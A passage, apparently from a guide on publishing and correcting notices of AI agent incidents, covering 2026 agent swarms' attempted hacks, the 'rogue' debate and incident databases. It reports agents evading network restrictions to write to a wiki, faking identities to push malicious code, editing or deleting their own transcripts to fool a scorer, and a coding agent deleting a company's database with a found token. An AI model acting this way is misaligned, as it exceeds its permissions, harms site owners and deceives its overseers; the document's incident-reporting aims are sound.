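> We link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian health institute to the agents that OpenAI ran on DSEWiki. These were probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. We have not linked the attempt on the University of New Mexico to any company. None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded.

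Before speaking to reporters, authors can prepare a page listing what they are and are not claiming. They can also offer to check technical sentences, since a journalist who won't share a draft may still read those sentences aloud. If related news breaks on the same day, they should explain how it differs from their findings. Transluce added a note that the Australian prime minister's announcement was "likely overlapping" with its own report. The note was reasonable, but it would have helped to add that the researchers had found only failed attempts.

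### The dispute over "rogue"

Cable and colleagues used "rogue" in the title of their first report, and much of the press uses it too. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* urged journalists not to exaggerate the humanity of machines.

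The critics' best argument is that "rogue" draws attention away from a company's responsibility for how it deployed the agent. Newport explained in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that an agent is a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. A company chose to connect that program to powerful tools and leave it running unsupervised.

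*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that held the company's main database. Calling the agent rogue doesn't explain why such a powerful token was in that file.

The researchers' best argument is that agents broke restrictions. Von Arx and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI's agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, and that writing "was blocked". Techdirt itself quotes an account from the UK's AI Security Institute of behavior that "malfunction" would describe poorly. An agent created fake identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, and when somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

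Redwood Research reported that agents in the Hugging Face hack studied how to fake or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check their methods. One reader replied to Newport that describing agents by their beliefs and goals produces testable predictions. For example, agents that expected no such check would probably have done much less of this.

Newport's essay also shows that an unexciting explanation can mislead. He first described the "swarm" as one program handing parts of its task to helpers. On September 1 he corrected this, because METR's report implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent programs. Surprisingly, those programs had begun to leave each other messages.

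Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, goes further and argues that the agents' actions were unexpected but that OpenAI had not restricted them. He was writing mainly about the government databases, and relied on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that mentioned the agents' "use of internet access during training and evaluation". But internet access isn't permission to attack websites, and there apparently was a restriction on DSEWiki. Only OpenAI's records would show exactly what it had forbidden.

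Much of this is a disagreement about emphasis, because a restriction that agents got around is also one that the operator failed to enforce. For outsiders, "rogue" has a more basic problem. It implies that nobody told the agents to do what they did, and outsiders rarely know what instructions the agents had. Cable and colleagues used the word even in the report that covers the Canadian attempts, whose operator they did not identify. A notice can describe both the agents' actions and the operator's part without it:

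> OpenAI's agents posted to a public wiki, although the company had apparently tried to block them from doing more than reading the web.

If the operator is unknown, the authors can write:

> AI agents tested a government website for security holes while apparently looking up divorce records. We do not know who ran them or what instructions they had.

"Unauthorised" is usually safe to use, because a website's owner can confirm that nobody had permission. "Unintended" describes what the operator wanted, so an outsider should use it only when reporting the operator's own account. "Swarm" implies coordination. Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that the Tencent agents coordinated, so they used "fleet" instead.

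### Releasing the data

Raw data lets other people test a claim without trusting whoever made it. In late September, Majid and colleagues at Asymmetric examined the requests to the US Department of Education that Transluce had studied. They found the hacking attempts but did not verify that any had succeeded, which supported both Transluce's claim and its limits. They could do this because the requests were in a public archive. If an outsider holds the only copy, nobody else can repeat the analysis until the outsider releases the data.

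Data can also expose the people whose systems or passcodes agents used. Fortune (2026) reported that Kenneth DeGraff traced one such passcode to an obscure page on GitHub, where programmers share code. A dataset with the page's address would have led readers to the passcode, so authors should search their files for passcodes before releasing anything.

People who publish a notice can't control how far its details spread. On the day the DSEWiki data came out, Willison reprinted one of the agents' tips for getting round OpenAI's network restrictions. Few people could have used that tip because it depended on OpenAI's set-up, but a working attack on common software could have spread just as quickly.

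The notice may reach agents that are still running, as well as pranksters who might imitate the published traces. Eicher and colleagues published a preliminary report on October 4, while the agents on Tencent's cloud were active. A message that then appeared in one of the agents' online drop boxes suggested that they had learned of the report. The volunteers responded by adding text, invisible to human readers, that advertised a service for agents. They used the service to ask running agents about their model, surroundings and operator. One agent replied that it was in a restricted Tencent environment, but refused to give further technical details for security reasons.

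The hidden text produced unusual evidence, but other authors shouldn't copy this method in a public notice. An agent that has read a report may repeat the report's conclusions, so its answers are weaker evidence for them. Hidden text also gives people and agents different versions of the same document, and agents with no connection to the incident may act on the hidden part. The volunteers did explain what they had done ten days later, in their full report.

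Publishing everything that is safe to release right away makes most sense when nobody knows which other sites the agents have used, as with DSEWiki. If an incident affected only one or two parties, authors can release the data in stages. They can publish the counts, the times and a redacted sample with the notice, and show the complete file to an independent reviewer, whose name and conclusions they also publish. They can publish the rest once the owners have closed any security holes. Until then, readers have to trust the reviewer, so the notice should also disclose the reviewer's interests.

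## Recording the incident and correcting errors

Once a notice is public, its authors can submit it to a database that researchers and officials search. An entry makes the incident easier to find and compare with others. It also spreads any mistake, because people download the data and count entries without reading the original notice. The authors therefore need to keep checking the entry as well as their own page.

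### How the main databases work

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near harm from AI systems. Aviation's safety record inspired it, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). AIAAIC lists controversies as well as incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically. The table compares the rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), AIAAIC's submission form (*Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*), and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

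| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Anyone who gives a real name and email address, which AIAAIC keeps confidential | Nobody yet; the OECD is developing a submission process |
| Evidence | At least one public source for the date, system, mechanism and harm | Links to trusted news, research or investigations | News articles |
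| How it marks allegations | "Alleged" developer, deployer and harmed party; "reportedly" or "allegedly" in titles | No marking on the form, which asks for "actual or potential" impacts | Labels each event an incident or a hazard, with a general warning about errors |
| Who edits | Human editors | Reviewers who apply a user guide | Language models |
| How to change an entry | Submit a new source, which editors use to revise it | Write through the contact link | The methodology gives no procedure |

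For now, an outsider can get an incident into the OECD monitor only through news coverage. The OECD column may seem to conflict with the survey by Longpre and colleagues, which lists an OECD reporting form, but that survey also covered proposed forms.

The AI Incident Database suits outsiders best, because a notice they publish themselves can serve as the source. Its editors prefer primary documents, such as court filings and company disclosures, followed by independent reports with clear sourcing. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. They don't decide whether an allegation is true.

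Editors match their wording to the evidence. They use "allegedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit, but not for an event that a company has admitted. If the company settles without admitting anything, the claim stays "alleged". Editors must not guess the developer from a system's style or from which models are most popular. If nobody knows who ran the system, they leave the database's "deployer" field blank or enter a role the evidence supports, such as "scammers". They avoid the label "Unknown" because it conveys nothing and distorts the database's counts.

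AIAAIC's form requires the name of the organisation that developed or operated the system, though the system's name is optional. This is awkward for an outsider who can't identify the organisation. They should write "unknown" in the organisation field, as on FLARE-AI's form.

### Cases that are hard to record

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the cases that the database's editors found most difficult. Some incidents have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, and many children went into foster care. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to those families stopped. In other cases, a source groups many events together. US regulators investigated more than a dozen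 Tesla crashes as a group, and the reports gave too little detail to separate them.

Paeth and colleagues also distinguish unavailable information from unattainable information. An agent's logs are unavailable to an outsider, but the operator may release them. If the operator has deleted them, they are unattainable, and no reporting law can recover them. Whether the harm would have happened without the AI is often unattainable too. An outsider's list of unknowns should list the two separately, so that readers can see which gaps somebody could still fill.

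In one of the database's classification schemes, editors mark each technical detail as "known" or "potential" so that they can upgrade it later. This works well for circumstantial evidence, but as of 2024, editors had applied the scheme to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. Most entries depended on words like "reportedly", which don't show how strong the evidence is.

When a swarm visits dozens of websites, editors have to decide how many incidents to record. Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for the whole campaign and another for a single event within it, if each is useful by itself. Editors can link the two as "related incidents", which doesn't imply a common cause. The database also has a stricter category, "variant", for separate events that involve the same AI system and similar causes and harms. If the system is unknown, a "related" link is safer, because calling the event a variant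 would attribute it to the same system as the other event.

### Weak points

All these databases depend heavily on what journalists notice. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. A database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If each filter passed half of the incidents that reached it, to use an invented figure, fewer than 2% would enter the database. Dramatic events that harm English speakers in rich countries pass most easily, while slow harms to people no reporter talks to may never appear.

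Volunteers fill few of these gaps. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists no incentive for reporting to either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 84% of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors had read an article about an incident and sent it in. An outsider who submits an incident that no newspaper has covered therefore adds one that the database would probably have missed.

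The OECD monitor can turn one event into many entries. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

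Human editing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 12 entries for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three general stories. An automated script estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the general stories. Anyone who cites a count from either database should read the entries first.

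Automatic labelling creates another kind of error. In March 2026, news outlets covered the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of 698 possible cases of scheming. The monitor listed this coverage as one AI incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. A study isn't an event in which an AI system harmed somebody. The entry also combines hundreds of separate events, so any that also has its own entry will be counted twice.

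The machine-written summary refers to "nearly 700 real-world cases" but leaves out that most only just met the researchers' threshold and that some may have been fake. The label's explanation counts "risks to critical infrastructure" as harm to it, although the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual disruption.

The monitor also labels each article and gives the event the most common label. Here, it labeled 14 articles "incident" and one "hazard", on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported. The 14 matching labels aren't independent, since all 15 articles describe the same study and two have the same headline. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't verify the news it collects. Such a monitor is useful for finding articles, but an entry in it adds almost nothing to the evidence for an incident.

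### What two older systems do with unproven reports

Governments have long collected reports of harm from products before anyone has proved the cause. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has published consumers' reports of dangerous products on SaferProducts.gov since 2011. The agency tries to send each report to the manufacturer within five business days, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile. It must publish the report by the tenth business day after sending it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publication of reports of harm* (2026). The manufacturer can have its comment published with the report.

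A manufacturer can also claim that a report is materially inaccurate, but it can't keep the report private just by disputing it. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), CPSC publishes the report on the tenth day even if it hasn't decided on the claim, and makes any correction within seven business days of its decision. A law passed in 2011 allows a short extra delay for such claims.

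Manufacturers objected that ten business days was too short to investigate an accident. They also complained that lawyers and campaigners could report harm they hadn't seen, and that a false report would damage a brand even if the agency later removed it. They had some reason to worry. In 2011 a company sued anonymously to stop CPSC from publishing a report that linked its product to a baby's death, and a judge found the report misleading and blocked its publication. The judge also kept most of the case secret, which an appeals court ruled unconstitutional in 2014.

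The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs FAERS, a database of suspected drug side effects. Patients and doctors can report to it voluntarily, and drug companies must pass on reports they receive. The FDA warns that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the problem, that several reports may describe the same case, and that the totals can't show how common a side effect is. Publicity and lawsuits can also increase the number of reports, and manufacturers cite this when they dispute what a rise means.

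A warning label doesn't keep bad reports out of a database. The doctor James Laidler once reported to VAERS, the equivalent American database for vaccines, that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the system accepted the report. By his account, someone later called him about it and deleted it with his permission.

An AI incident database could copy SaferProducts.gov's fixed comment period of ten business days. That would be too long to wait before warning people about continuing harm, but it is reasonable for a permanent record, which the outsider can submit after the public notice. Publishing the company's reply next to the allegation would help both the company and readers. The rule that an allegation can be published without a reply matters even more, because AI companies often don't answer outsiders.

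CPSC doesn't publish anonymous reports or reports whose manufacturer it can't identify. The AI database should not copy the second rule, which would exclude many of the incidents that outsiders found in 2026. It would be better to publish these incidents with the developer and operator left blank, and invite companies to check their logs.

FAERS has two features that would help with later changes. Each case has a number and a version, so a follow-up report can update the case instead of creating another one. Each drug in a case also has a role, such as "primary suspect" or a drug the patient was also taking at the time. Roles would be useful when several companies were certainly involved in an AI incident but nobody knows who was at fault. They would be unfair to a company that may not have been involved at all. A drug is listed in FAERS because a patient reportedly took it, whereas an outsider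 may have only a few clues that a particular company's agent was involved.

### After publication

Outsiders who publish a notice should log every reply, with its date, its exact words and the records the company says it searched. They should also set dates to review the notice, such as 30 days and six months after publication, and review it sooner if important evidence arrives. Without set dates, they may move on to another investigation and leave an outdated accusation online for years.

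New evidence should change the notice in proportion to its strength. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a company ran the agents, and the company denies it without giving details. The outsider guesses that a company would issue such a denial 90% of the time if it wasn't responsible and 30% of the time if it was, perhaps because its press office hadn't checked. The probability that the company ran the agents then falls to 33%. A denial that describes a search of the right logs is stronger evidence. If a company would issue one 50% of the time when it wasn't responsible and 5% of the time when it was, the probability falls from 60% to 13%.

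| New evidence | Change to the notice |
|---|---|
| The company doesn't reply | Give the dates of the messages; leave the probability alone |
| The company denies responsibility without details | Put the denial beside the inference and lower the probability somewhat |
| The company describes a search of the relevant logs and finds nothing | Lower the probability a lot, or withdraw the attribution |
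| Another operator claims responsibility but shows no records | Report the claim and call the attribution disputed |
| Another operator's logs match details that nobody has published | Correct the attribution |

Outsiders who publish incident notices can correct them the way scientific journals correct papers. A journal issues a correction if a detail is wrong but the main finding stands, an "expression of concern" if there is serious doubt that it can't yet resolve, and a retraction if the findings are unreliable. A retracted paper normally stays online, clearly marked, with the reasons. Similarly, if an incident happened but the publisher of the notice blamed the wrong company, they should retract the attribution and keep the observations.

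A correction belongs at the top of the original page, where requilence added OpenAI's explanation to the mistaken warning about ChatGPT. It should give the date, the old claim, the new claim and the reason for the change. The authors also need to fix the title and the link description, and keep the old version available so that people who quoted it can see what changed.

A correction on the original page won't reach everyone who saw the mistake. In 2020 Jodi Schneider and colleagues studied citations of a medical trial that a journal had retracted in 2008 because its data were false. Of the 112 later citations they could check in context, 107 didn't mention the retraction. The study covered only one paper, but outsiders who publish an incident notice have even less help spreading a correction, since no library catalogue marks a withdrawn blog post. They should write to everyone they originally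 notified, starting with any company they wrongly named, and then contact the journalists who covered the story and the databases that listed it.

### The Canadian archive as a database entry

The attempted attacks on Library and Archives Canada are a borderline case for the AI Incident Database. A failed attack can count as near harm if a real target was in credible danger and a failed step or outside circumstance prevented the harm. But Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to count every blocked probe. The attacks Cable and colleagues reported were rudimentary, and the public traces don't show how close they came to working, so an editor could reasonably classify them as an "issue", the database's term for a potential harm.

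Suppose the editor accepts it as an incident. The description below is illustrative and follows the database's rules:

> On May 28 and June 9, 2026, AI agents reportedly sent 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada while looking for old divorce records. Thirteen of the requests reportedly contained attempted attacks, which apparently failed. The research lab Transluce found the requests in a Portuguese web archive. The Canadian government reported no indication of a breach. Nobody has publicly identified the agents' operator.

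Transluce compared the attempts with OpenAI's earlier activity, but the description doesn't mention OpenAI. A summary this short has no room for the reasons behind the comparison or the doubts about it, and readers would remember only the name. The full comparison is in Transluce's report, which the editor attaches to the entry.

Suppose that in February 2027 Corvane, a fictional genealogy company, says it ran the agents. Its logs contain all 899 requests and match unpublished details in the Canadian archive's records. Corvane doesn't say which model it used.

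| Field | First entry | Revised entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Agents Reportedly Attempted to Hack Library and Archives Canada | Corvane's AI Agents Attempted to Hack Library and Archives Canada |
| Incident date | May 28, 2026 | May 28, 2026 |
| Alleged developer | Blank | Blank |
| Alleged deployer | Blank | Corvane; genealogy companies |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed party | Library and Archives Canada; government agencies | No change |
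| Implicated systems | AI agent systems | No change |
| Editor's note | Transluce attributes the requests to AI agents. The model, developer and operator are unknown. | 02/16/2027: Corvane confirmed that it ran the agents. Earlier versions named no operator. The model and developer are still unknown. |

The new description would begin, "On May 28 and June 9, 2026, AI agents run by the genealogy company Corvane sent 899 requests". It no longer needs "reportedly", because Corvane has admitted sending them. "Apparently failed" should stay unless the Canadian archive's records confirm or disprove the failure.

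The revision is easy because the first entry accused nobody. If a contributor had relied on a headline and listed OpenAI as the alleged deployer, the editor would have to remove the name, and copies of the database downloaded before then would still contain it. Whether or not the entry named OpenAI, an attached article that blamed the company would still appear under the corrected title, because editors preserve the text of their sources. Transluce could ask the outlet to correct the article, and could also submit its own correction to the database as a new source.

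Transluce would also have to update its report, even though it never firmly blamed OpenAI. The list of similarities to OpenAI's agents would still be accurate, but it would now mislead readers. The correction could say:

> Correction, February 17, 2027: Corvane has confirmed that it ran the agents that targeted Library and Archives Canada, and its logs match the archive's records. We had noted similarities to activity we attributed to OpenAI, but they did not indicate a common operator. Our counts and dates have not changed.

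If Corvane's agents used the Portuguese archive the same way OpenAI's did, that tactic is weaker evidence of who ran a swarm, and the researchers should recheck any other attribution that relied on it. They should also tell the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security about the finding, since it may still be searching for the wrong company's traffic.

The OECD monitor would be the hardest to correct. It generates an entry's summary when it adds the event, and articles about Corvane would appear more than four months after the first ones. The monitor would probably list them as a second incident and leave the first entry unchanged. Transluce could send the OECD links to both entries and ask it to merge them, but until it did, anyone counting entries would find two attacks on the archive instead of one.
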